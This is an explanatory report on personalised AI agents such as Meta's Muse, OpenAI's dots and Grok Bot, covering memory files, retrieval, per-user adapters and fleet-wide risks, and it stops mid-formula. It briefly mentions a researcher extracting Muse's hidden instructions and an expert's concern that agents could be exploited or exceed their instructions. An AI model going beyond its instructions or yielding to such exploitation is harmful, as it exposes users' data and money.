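# Risks from Personalised AI Agents Trained on Individual Users' Data and Values

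## What a personalised AI agent is

A personalised AI agent, or personal agent, is an AI system that draws on one person's history, knowledge and values to act for that person, such as by sending messages, booking travel or buying things. Meta, OpenAI and xAI all launched such products in the second half of 2026. An agent needs wide access to someone's life to be useful, and that access is one source of risk because the agent can leak what it holds or act on it badly. The other source is scale, since a single company may run millions of personal agents on the same model, and a fault in the model or a decision by the company can affect all of them at once.

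### Basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on general data, mostly text, and that it or others can then adapt to many uses. The model contains billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights encode a great deal about language and the world, though nobody can find a particular fact by reading them. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

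The context is the text the model receives when it produces an answer. It contains the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or search results that seem useful. Given a context c, a model with weights θ assigns a probability p(y | c; θ) to each possible continuation y, and the system chooses among the likely ones. Yesterday's conversation affects today's answer only if software puts some record of it into c or somebody has used it to change θ.

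Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. Some fine-tuning works by imitation, where the examples contain good answers and training makes similar answers more likely. Other fine-tuning uses a reward signal, a score for each answer the model produces, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.

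An agent combines a model with software that can act. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) explains that chatbots answer questions and retrieve information but do not act for the user. An agent could in principle receive a colleague's email, work out a reply and send it. It works in a loop. The model produces text that names a tool, such as a calendar or a web browser, and gives an instruction for it. The software runs the instruction and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to produce the next step. The loop ends when the task is complete or when a person has to decide something.

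### Where a user's data can enter

Personalisation is any change that makes a model behave differently for one user because of that user's data. The data can enter through the context, the weights or the reward signal.

The simplest method is to personalise the agent through the model's context. The system keeps a profile (a stored description of the user) or a memory (records from earlier sessions) and inserts the relevant parts into the context before the model answers. The weights stay the same for every user. A new fact takes effect as soon as it reaches the context, and a user with access to the stored text can read and delete it. The weakness is that a record has no effect unless a search procedure selects it for the current request.

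A company could also put a user's data into the model's weights, for example by fine-tuning the model on the user's old emails so that it tends to write like them. The company would normally train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for that one user, and leave the shared weights unchanged. The content of the emails then influences every answer without any search. The user can't inspect what the adapter stores as readable sentences, and deleting the original emails does not undo the training.

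The reward signal comes from the user's ratings, corrections and choices between alternatives. From these, a system can estimate a score r(c, y) for how much this particular user would approve of answer y in situation c. It can use the score to fine-tune the model's weights further, or to select the best of several candidate answers. The reward signal deserves separate treatment from imitation because it carries information about what the user wants rather than what the user has done. For example, someone who always answers email at midnight may not want an agent that does the same.

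Companies describe their products in terms that fit any of these methods. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each of OpenAI's agents learns its owner's preferences from feedback. That description would fit a saved note, an adapter or a reward model, and the difference matters a good deal to a user who wants the agent to forget something.

### An example: dinner for friends

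Suppose a user, Ruth, types "Arrange a dinner for my friends next Friday." Her agent has a memory of past conversations, an adapter trained on her sent email, and a reward model based on her ratings of earlier suggestions. A real product might have only one of these.

The software first searches the memory for records relevant to the request. One line, from a conversation in March, reads "Tom can't eat shellfish." With that line in its context, the model leaves out a seafood restaurant it would otherwise have listed first. The search might have missed the line, since the March conversation was about a holiday and nobody mentioned dinner. The agent would then have planned the evening as if Tom could eat anything. The record might also be wrong, perhaps because the allergy is his brother's. Ruth could then open the memory and correct it.

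Next the agent checks the calendar and drafts an invitation, which the adapter shapes. Ruth's old messages are short, announce a time instead of asking for one, and nearly always go to the same five people. The draft follows the same pattern, although no record contains an instruction to do so. Ruth is happy with the tone, but since the training she has become friends with a new colleague, Dana, who is not among the five. She can type "invite Dana too", which will probably work this time. But the tendency to invite the same five people stays in the weights, so the agent may well leave Dana out the next time Ruth asks.

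Two restaurants have a table free. One is cheap and loud, and the other is quiet and costs twice as much. The stored facts and Ruth's writing habits do not settle the choice, so the agent uses the reward model. Ruth has usually rated cheaper suggestions higher, so the loud restaurant scores better and the agent books it. But most of those ratings were for weekday lunches. For an evening with friends she has not seen in months, she would gladly have paid more for a place where they could hear each other. Although her ratings were honest, the general preference the system inferred from them does not hold for this dinner.

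A chatbot would have given Ruth a list of suggestions to check. The agent has already written to her friends and perhaps paid a deposit, so its mistakes affect other people before she notices them. She also cannot easily tell from the result what went wrong. If a guest is missing, the cause could be the adapter, an out-of-date record or a failed search, and each needs a different fix.

### The products of autumn 2026

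Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for them. ABC News reported that each Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a software-defined computer in a data centre, which holds the agent and the user's data. Muse connects to Instagram, Gmail, Google Calendar, Stripe and Shopify, according to AiSeek's *MetaがAIエージェント「Muse」を日本で提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news summary. It uses Plaid, a service that links payment apps to bank accounts, for purchases. It also learns about its user from their conversations. Meta launched Muse in Japan on 23 October, and it launched in the United Kingdom on 24 November, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (2026).

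OpenAI announced its own agents, dots, on 29 September. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* that each user began with one dot and set limits on what it could do alone. Every dot has its own cloud computer, which the user can open to watch it work. Riley reported that dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, can work on the user's laptop. When dots have no assigned task, they look for useful work, with read-only access to the user's apps. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

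On 2 December OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager. Plus users in the United States also gained access to Wallet, which completes purchases once the user approves them.

Grok Bot is made by xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which released a test version to paying subscribers on 11 August. A user can have several bots, which share one cloud computer and sign in to the user's existing tools, including email. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes the bots as remembering conversations and learning how the user likes things done. Version 1.0, released on 2 November, lets a whole team share a bot in Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), a shared bot learns from everyone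 it works with. It fits the idea of a personal agent less well, because it draws on the data and preferences of several people, who may not agree.

Muse has the best public usage figures. On an earnings call in October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Muse had more than 10 million users and that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it every day. More than a quarter of engaged users had bought something through it, spending over $200 on average, according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. The daily figure agrees with an estimate from the market research firm Sensor Tower, which counted 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, according to Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). These numbers predate the launches in Japan and the United Kingdom. Zuckerberg also said that Meta was building capacity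 to serve more than a billion people within a few years.

OpenAI and SpaceXAI appear not to have published comparable counts. ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers on 2 December, according to 新浪网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026). Those totals are a rough guide to how many people OpenAI could offer a dot to, but give little indication of how many have used one.

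### Risks to one user and risks across a fleet

A developer's fleet is all the personal agents it operates. The agents in a fleet have different data. Ruth's agent has her memory and calendar, and her neighbour's has his. The separate cloud computers of Muse and dots help keep this data apart. But the agents share a base model, the foundation model the developer runs them on. An adapter would change that model's behaviour for one user without replacing it. The agents also share an operator. OpenAI, for instance, automatically reviews any action by a dot that could involve a user's accounts or share information, and its monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern.

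The agents also share an update channel, the route by which the developer changes the model or the software for everyone. When dots launched, they all ran on one model, GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that in November OpenAI introduced a system that sends different tasks to different models, and some tasks began to run on the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. A fleet can therefore have a handful of base models instead of one. The developer still chooses among them, and a dot's behaviour could change from one week to the next even if its owner changed nothing.

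One way to separate the two kinds of risk is to ask whether the harm could still occur if only one personal agent existed. If so, it is a risk to the individual user. Examples include Ruth's unsuitable restaurant, a leaked medical record and an unauthorised payment. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz declined to give any commercial agent access to email, banking or health records, saying that outsiders could exploit the agent or that it could go beyond its instructions.

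Fleet risks arise only when many agents have something in common. For example, 2.5 million agents might be in daily use, each with a one in a thousand chance of making a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about 2,500 users suffer one each day, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 150. If every error comes from a single shared fault, nothing happens on most days, but about once every three years all 2.5 million agents fail together. The average is the same in both cases. A bank or an airline could handle 2,500 mistaken instructions in a day, but perhaps not 2.5 million. Real systems lie between these two cases, and a faulty update moves them closer to the one where all the agents fail together.

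Some fleet risks involve no error that a user would recognise. Suppose a change to the base model raises the chance of an agent booking a particular restaurant chain from 10 to 11 per cent. Someone who books 20 dinners a year would eat there 2.2 times on average instead of twice, and could not detect the difference. Across a million such users, the chain gains 200,000 bookings a year at the expense of its competitors. Finding the shift would require records from many agents, and the developer that made the change is the most likely to have them.

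## How agents record a user's life in profiles and memory

Muse and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, both store their records about a user in text files. Software adds to these files as the user talks and loads parts of them into the context when a new request arrives. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini work in a broadly similar way. The products differ mainly in how much they infer beyond what the user said and how much of the resulting record the user can see.

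### The memory cycle

Ruth's sister is coming home from abroad and has asked Ruth, by phone, to look at flats in Leeds for her. Ruth herself is not moving. Her agent begins by reading whatever is new in her conversations and connected accounts:

> Email from a letting agent, 4 October: "Here are the three Leeds flats you asked about. You can view them on the 17th."
>
> Message from Ruth to her agent, 6 October: "Cancel my class on the 17th, I'm going to look at flats in Leeds."

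Next, a model extracts facts. It rewrites the new material as short statements, ideally with a date and a source:

> Ruth asked a letting agent about flats in Leeds. (Email, 4 October)
>
> Ruth is viewing flats in Leeds on 17 October. (Message, 6 October)

Both statements are true. The model then infers what the facts suggest about Ruth's traits, relationships and goals. Most people who view flats want to live in one, and the phone call left no text for the agent to read, so it makes a reasonable guess that happens to be wrong:

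> Goal: Ruth plans to move to Leeds within a few months.

The software stores this alongside older records. It may merge several into one, drop the dates and sources to save space, or add advice for later use:

> Goals: moving to Leeds around the new year.
>
> Preferences: avoid long contracts near her current home.

The second line depends on the first, but nothing in the stored text connects them.

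In November, Ruth asks for a gym near her office. Her records are too long to send to the model in full, so the software retrieves a few. One common method, dense retrieval, uses a model to turn the request and each record into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For a request vector q and a record vector m, the software can calculate the similarity as

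cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software takes the records with the highest scores. A gym membership is a contract, so the line about contracts scores higher than the line about Leeds.

Finally, the software places the retrieved record in the context with the request:

> About the user: avoid long contracts near her current home.
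>
> Request: find me a gym near my office.

The model recommends a £45 monthly membership, although the same gym charges £30 a month for a full year. Ruth assumes the agent has compared the prices and accepts. If she stays for a year, she overpays by £180.

The agent then uses her purchase in its next round of inferences. "Ruth chose a monthly membership over a cheaper annual one" looks like further evidence that she is leaving, although the agent itself recommended the monthly option. In December the agent mentions the move, and Ruth finally sees the error. She types "I'm not moving, my sister is", and the software deletes the goal. The advice about contracts stays because the software has no record of where it came from. The letting agent's emails are also still in her inbox, so a later reading could produce the same goal again. A more careful system would list the facts behind each inference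 and the other records that depend on it, and check them all after a correction.

### Muse's pages on users and their contacts

The public knows more about Muse's memory than about most agents' memory because users can open the files and session logs that contain its internal instructions. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which drew on those instructions, Muse updates its records every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night. The records cover the user and the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, whether or not those people use Muse. A contact's page can include how they met the user, the pair's shared interests and past arguments, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group.

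Meta also instructs Muse to infer the user's goals, including ones the user has never stated, to note which kinds of nudge the user responds to, and to pass on lessons for improving the product, with names removed. The unstated goals are most exposed to Ruth's problem, because the model infers them from other facts and has no statement from the user to keep as evidence. Hourly updates mean 8,760 passes through the records a year, and each pass could correct a wrong goal or build on it.

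WIRED obtained the instructions from Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher who had extracted them from Muse. Joshi told WIRED that Meta was "trying to know you like a friend, which is honestly pretty creepy." According to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), WIRED also reported that a contact's page has the headings Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. A page may start nearly empty and gradually fill with birthdays, past trips, resolved conflicts and ongoing matters such as a friend's move to a new apartment. Muse also records how close the two people are and what the relationship seems to need. Under Strengthening, it suggests ways to improve the relationship, such as conversation starters. Pages can also cover people the user only follows.

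The report also says that, as a safeguard, Muse may use only the evidence it has, and Meta tells it that an invented detail is worse than a blank page. That rule should reduce fabrication, but it would not have helped Ruth, whose agent misread real evidence rather than inventing any. Carissa Véliz, an associate professor at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told WIRED that inferences are a concern whether they are right or wrong. A correct one can reveal something the user never chose to tell anyone.

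Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters most to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that users can tell it to forget specific things. But users share much of this information without selecting it. A single decision to connect an inbox lets Muse read years of messages that other people wrote. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, said on X that Meta wants users to be able to see the files. TIME found it unclear whether most users know they can.

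Many users would find the contact pages useful. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse will remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations, and a page on Tom would have kept the shellfish restaurant off Ruth's list more reliably than a search through old chats. The instructions are good evidence of what Meta designed Muse to record, but neither news report measured how often the resulting pages are accurate.

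### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude began as chatbots and now also carry out tasks. ChatGPT does this through dots, and Claude does it through Cowork, an agent for office work. The table draws on the companies' help pages and announcements, and on press reports about Gemini.

| Assistant | Material it draws on | What it keeps | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
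| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail | A broad summary that a background process keeps revising, or an older-style list of separate memories | An overview the user can correct, and some of the sources behind an answer |
| Gemini | Past chats and, if the user connects them, Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search and Maps | Details learned from chats; it looks up material in connected apps when a request calls for it | A summary, sorted into categories, that the user can edit |
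| Claude | Chats and Cowork tasks that run in the cloud | Short files, one for each topic, written during the conversation | The files themselves, which the user can edit or delete |

The last column matters most to someone in Ruth's position. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that the list of files contains everything Claude remembers, so Ruth could find the line about contracts by reading through it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's overview can leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. If Ruth did not find the line about contracts in either place, ChatGPT might still have a record of it.

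Google added Gemini's memory summary only in November 2026. It is officially for adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan, though Keverenge (2026) found it working in a browser on a free account abroad (*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete* (2026) describes the summary as covering details learned from chats. That would leave out an email that Gemini finds in Gmail while answering a question. The omission would matter because emails misled Ruth's agent as much as anything she typed did.

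The assistants also differ in how they handle sensitive subjects. By default, Claude does not save information about subjects such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that some items, including government ID numbers and criminal history, stay out of memory even if the user asks Claude to save them. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. Gemini aims not to raise assumptions about a user's health unprompted, but will discuss the subject when asked. One drawback of Claude's default, in Anthropic's example, is that Claude will not remember a user's gluten allergy when it suggests recipes unless the user turns on sensitive topics.

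A user can correct any of these memories, but only after noticing the mistake. Ruth had no reason to look until the agent mentioned Leeds, two months after it made the error. Deleting the original chat might not have helped, because ChatGPT and Claude can both keep a saved memory after the chat it came from is deleted.

### Limited context, missed records and stale facts

The context has a fixed maximum size, measured in tokens, or pieces of words. Gemini 3, Google's most advanced model at the start of 2026, had a limit of a million tokens. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that limit by orders of magnitude. If they came to 100 million tokens, at most 1 per cent of them would fit in the context for each request. Google's software therefore selects and condenses material first, a step Google calls context packing.

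Giving a model more of a user's records can make its predictions less accurate. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, information about a user. When the model predicted the rating a user would give a product, its average error was 0.42 points with one retrieved record, 0.375 with two and 0.393 with four. With a written profile and no retrieved records, the error was 0.304, and adding one record to the profile raised it to 0.357.

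The pattern changed when the model had to write titles for scholarly papers in the user's style. The score measured how many words the model's title shared with the real one, so higher was better. The profile alone scored 0.491, the profile plus one record scored 0.512, and four records without a profile scored 0.516. Larger models may handle irrelevant records better, but a personal agent deals with dinner plans, invoices and holidays on the same day, and a setting that suits one task may be wrong for another.

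Facts also go out of date. OpenAI's first memory system, from 2024, stored separate notes such as "I'm in Singapore", and ChatGPT could keep recommending restaurants there after the user had flown home. The technology site Thurrott, drawing on OpenAI's announcement of a replacement, reported that the notes could also contradict one another. The new system uses a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, to go through past chats and revise the memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a planned July trip to Singapore, which the system records as a past trip once July is over.

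Revision of this kind works well when a date shows that a fact is out of date, but many changes leave no such signal. Google's list of known faults includes suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, and recommending the sequel to a book the user returned the day after buying it. Its software can also wrongly infer from an order confirmation that the user kept the goods, or from concert tickets bought for a brother that the user likes the music. Google also warned on its help pages in early 2026 that deleting or updating an email or photo might not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

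One remedy is to give older records less weight. Cao and colleagues do this in an experimental system that turns a user's records into numbers instead of placing their text in the context. If a record has a relevance score s and is Δt old, the system lowers the score to

s − λ log(1 + Δt)

Training sets λ, which controls how fast old records lose influence. The system subtracts a similar term for the number of records added since. For example, with an invented λ of 0.1 and age in days, a record from yesterday would lose 0.07 and one from eight months ago would lose 0.55. Discounting by age suits a passing interest, but a system that used age alone would also push Tom's allergy down the list, even though it is as true in November as it was in March.

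### How accurate long-term memory is

OpenAI tested three versions of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, on the paid Plus and Pro plans. One test checked whether ChatGPT used the right facts about the user, such as which camera they owned when they asked about accessories. Another checked whether it followed known preferences, such as suggesting meatless meals to a vegetarian. The third used questions whose correct answers had changed over time.

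Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores for the last two versions:

| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The error rate on the questions about time fell by almost half in a year, from 47.8 to 24.9 per cent, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong. The 2026 scores date from June, so newer versions may do better. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* notes that the figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI chose the questions, and real users may ask easier or harder ones.

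An error rate that is tolerable in a chat can be a serious problem for an agent, because one task may depend on several facts. Suppose Ruth's next dinner depends on five facts, and the agent gets each one right 82.8 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 0.828⁵, or about 39 per cent, of the time. The true figure could be higher, since a single search may find several related facts. Checking with the user before sending anything would also catch some mistakes.

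As OpenAI describes them, the tests measure whether ChatGPT properly uses what a user has told it, not whether the goals and traits a system infers are true. Ruth's agent could have passed all three, because it recalled its records correctly and followed the preference it had stored. Measuring the accuracy of inferences would mean asking users to review an agent's conclusions about them and mark the wrong ones. Even users might not be able to judge every conclusion about their unstated goals, since people are sometimes unsure what they want.

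### Why corrections do not reach the weights

Ruth's correction changes her agent's memory but not its weights, so it helps only when the software retrieves the correction and the model follows it. Google gives the example of a user who tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. If the note about steak is missing from the context, the model answers as it would for anyone with a similar history.

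Ruth's correction also leaves in place the general association that led to the error. Her agent's model had learned that viewing flats and moving house usually go together. That is normally a sound guess, and nobody would want her correction to remove it for everyone. But if she helps a friend look for a flat next year, the agent may make the same mistake about her again, unless the software retrieves the December correction and the model applies it.

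Conversations can reach the shared weights by a slower route, when a company uses them to train later models. Google trains on prompts and answers, and on the summaries and inferences that helped to produce the answers, but not directly on Gmail inboxes or photo libraries. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information unless the user opts out. Meta can also use what people ask Muse unless they opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A false inference like the one about Leeds could therefore end up in a training example. Ruth's correction might become another example, but further training would not find and reverse the effect of the first.

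## How a model's weights are trained on one user's data

A developer could train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on Ruth's data and leave the base model fixed, so that nothing changes for other users. In experiments, a model with such an adapter often predicts what a user will write or choose better than a model given a few of the user's retrieved records, though usually by a small margin. Work from autumn 2026 suggests that much of what these adapters learn is common to many users. No mass-market agent appears to train weights for each user yet, but there is one detailed proposal for doing so.

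### Low-rank adaptation

A language model consists largely of matrices, or tables of weights. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the output becomes

h = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns. The number 8 is the adapter's rank. A reduces x to eight numbers, and B turns those eight numbers into a change to the output. In a smaller example, the input and output are lists of three numbers and the rank is 1. If A is the row (1, 0, 0) and B is the column (0, 0, 2), the adapter adds twice the first input number to the third output number and changes nothing else.

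B normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training. The training program then goes through the user's history, which consists of situations c and the user's responses y, and adjusts A and B to reduce

L(A, B) = −Σ log p(y | c; W + BA)

The sum falls when the model gives a higher probability to what the user wrote. In Ruth's case, c might be an email from a friend and y her reply. After training, the model is more likely to write replies that resemble hers, even to emails that were not in the history.

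The adapter is small because, for one matrix of this size, A and B together contain only 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. Researchers often adapt two matrices in every layer of the model. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 64 × 65,536, or about 4.2 million weights, which take up 8.4 megabytes at 16 bits each. Adapters for a million users would take up 8.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Storing a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each user would take 14 petabytes, about 1,700 times as much. The developer can keep one copy of the base model in memory and add each user's adapter when that user sends a request.

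### What a private adapter adds to retrieval

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced One PEFT Per User (OPPU), which trains a separate adapter on each user's history. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers LoRA and similar methods.) They tested it on LaMP, a public benchmark in which a model predicts what a particular person did, such as how they rated a product or titled a paper. They first trained Llama-2-7B, an open model, on each task with other people's data, then trained a separate adapter for each of the 100 users with the longest histories.

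The adapter alone did better than a single retrieved record on four of the seven tasks, measured by accuracy, rating error or the number of words shared with the real text. Retrieval was better at sorting news articles and paraphrasing tweets, and the two tied on headlines. Using both usually worked best. On average, adding an adapter improved scores by 2.5 per cent over retrieval alone and by 7.2 per cent over a written profile alone.

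Some of the larger gains were measured on small test sets. For product ratings, the average error fell from 0.214 stars with retrieval to 0.179 with an adapter, a drop of 16 per cent. But the test covered only 112 reviews, so the total error fell from 24 stars to 20.

The adapter had a clearer advantage when the user's history had little to do with the request. When the researchers kept only the 100 least relevant records for each user, the word-overlap score with retrieval on scholarly titles fell from 0.505 to 0.475, about the same as with no personalisation. An adapter trained on the same records still scored 0.493. This matters for an agent like Ruth's, whose search could easily miss the note about Tom's shellfish allergy. An adapter needs no search, although it learns a general writing habit more easily than a single fact.

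These users also had far more history than a new customer would. Their average history ranged from 56 records for film tagging to 960 for product ratings.

### Adapters generated from a profile

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test in which training an OPPU adapter took about 20 seconds per user. At that rate, training a million adapters would take 237 days on the same hardware, and the developer would have to retrain them to include new data. The paper's alternative, Profile-to-PEFT, uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network.

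The system first summarises the user's history and adds a few relevant records. An embedding model turns this text into a vector, from which the hypernetwork produces A and B for every adapted matrix. This takes 0.57 seconds. The researchers trained the hypernetwork beforehand on many other users' data. For each user, the hypernetwork generated an adapter from earlier records, and the training program adjusted the hypernetwork according to how well the adapter predicted later records. This training took about seven and a half hours, and the time saved by faster generation makes up for it after roughly 1,450 users.

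The generated adapters were slightly better on average than the individually trained ones. On classification tasks they reached 58.0 per cent accuracy, against 56.8 for OPPU and 57.5 for a model with the user's whole history in its context. But results varied widely between tasks. OPPU was much better at predicting product ratings, with an error of 0.281 against 0.383 for the generated adapters, and a written profile in the context worked best for product reviews. The generated adapters' more consistent benefit was speed, as an answer took 40 milliseconds, against 462 with the whole history in the context.

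Google researchers have adapted the idea for phones, where the user's data would not have to leave the device. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary training needs too much memory. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 gigabytes for everything it runs, and the weights of one phone-sized model take 3.2 gigabytes. To generate an adapter, the phone only has to run the networks, which uses much less memory than training them. In tests with Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, generated adapters improved word overlap for more than three quarters of users in almost every set-up, compared with the best shared adapter. No method helped much with scholarly titles. *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) instead changes the training method so that it needs only forward passes through the model.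 In its time-ordered tests, the model trains on each user's history for at most 20 rounds.

A hypernetwork works best for people who resemble the users in its training data. Augenstein and colleagues expect it to serve an unusual person poorly, and think that only training on that person's own data would help much. Profile-to-PEFT found mixed results for the users who differed most from its training group. Generated adapters still had higher average accuracy than individually trained ones, 58.1 per cent against 52.8, but the individually trained ones again predicted product ratings better.

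### Whether every user needs a private adapter

A developer can save more storage by sharing one adapter among similar users. Thakur, Agrawal and Mukund (2025), in *Personas within Parameters*, sorted 200 users of the film site MovieLens into four groups and trained an adapter for each group. When the model also had a profile and a retrieved record, the group adapters predicted ratings with a typical error of 1.171 stars. A single adapter for everyone had an error of 1.337 when trained on about 2,100 examples and 1.150 when trained on about 5,200. The amount of training data seems to have mattered at least as much as the grouping.

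Another option is to share the adapter among all users and steer it with a short list of numbers for each one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, place a user vector z between the two shared matrices, so that the change to W becomes

ΔW = B diag(z) A

With a rank of 8, A reduces the input to eight numbers, z makes each of them larger or smaller for this user, and B turns the result into a change to the output. A small network infers the vector z from a few examples, so adding a new user requires no training. The method's lead over an individually trained adapter generally narrowed as users supplied more data. On HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants, its word-overlap score with one example per user was 0.416, compared with 0.389 for the adapter. With eight examples per user, the scores were 0.416 and 0.398. On PRISM, which uses real people's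 ratings of AI answers, placing eight examples in the context scored 5.84 for personalisation, compared with 5.79 for the vector.

In the most direct test of private adapters, *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (October 2026), Sui, Malla and colleagues first trained OPPU adapters for many users and compared them. Out of 4,096 possible directions, they identified 32 in which one group's adapters tended to change the model's output. Those 32 accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the changes made by other users' adapters, measured by squared size, while random directions accounted for less than 1 per cent. Separately trained adapters had therefore learned much of the same material.

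The researchers then measured how useful eight shared directions were for different requests. Their ranking was more consistent within one user's requests than between users, so people did differ. But differences between requests by the same person accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in film tagging and 61 per cent in news sorting. A fixed private adapter can't respond to those differences, because it applies the same change to W for every request.

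Their own system, LINEUP, learns 32 small shared adapters from a large group of users. A new user's history selects the candidates, and the current request determines how much weight each of four adapters receives. Finally, the system adjusts the model's internal vectors at selected points by

h′ = h + Vc

The matrix V is the same for everyone. For each user, the system trains only the eight numbers in c on that user's history, and these occupy 16 bytes. A million users would need about 167 megabytes, including the shared parts, compared with 8.4 terabytes for private adapters. The 167 megabytes does not include the users' histories, which the system also needs to choose among the shared adapters.

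The table compares the methods on Llama-2-7B. For product ratings, lower is better. Accuracy and word overlap are better when higher.

| Task | Shared training only | With one retrieved record | Private adapter (OPPU) | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| News categories, accuracy | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.822 |
| Product ratings, average error | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
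| News headlines, word overlap | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Scholarly titles, word overlap | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Tweet paraphrases, word overlap | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |
| Product reviews, word overlap | 0.296 | 0.322 | 0.346 | 0.402 |

LINEUP did best on every task, but the eight private numbers added little to its lead. Without them, accuracy on film tags fell only from 0.645 to 0.634, still higher than the private adapter's. When the researchers also chose the candidates at random instead of from the user's history, accuracy fell to 0.497. The system needed the user's history, but it could use that history without training many weights on it.

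On these benchmarks, users did better on average without a private adapter. It is less certain that users of a personal agent would. Sui and colleagues trained a separate set of shared adapters for each task, using data from between 274 and 19,899 other people who had done the same task. Ruth's agent arranges dinners, answers letting agents and cancels classes, and a developer may not have thousands of comparable records for each job. The researchers leave personalisation across tasks to future work.

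Sharing adapters also makes deletion requests harder to fulfil. If Ruth wants some emails removed from a private adapter, the developer can discard it and train a new one on the rest. But if her emails helped to train the shared adapters, they will still influence the adapters everybody uses after the developer discards her eight numbers.

### Training that continues as the user changes

Ruth's adapter still favours the five people she used to invite, because nobody has trained it since she met Dana. The developer could train it further on her latest messages, but this could cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples destroys what a model learned from old ones. The adapter might also learn Ruth's behaviour during a busy week as if it were a lasting change.

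Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, try to deal with both problems by training only on selected records. Their system compares how likely each new response is under the base model and under the user's current adapter:

S = (log p_base − log p_adapter) + α log p_base

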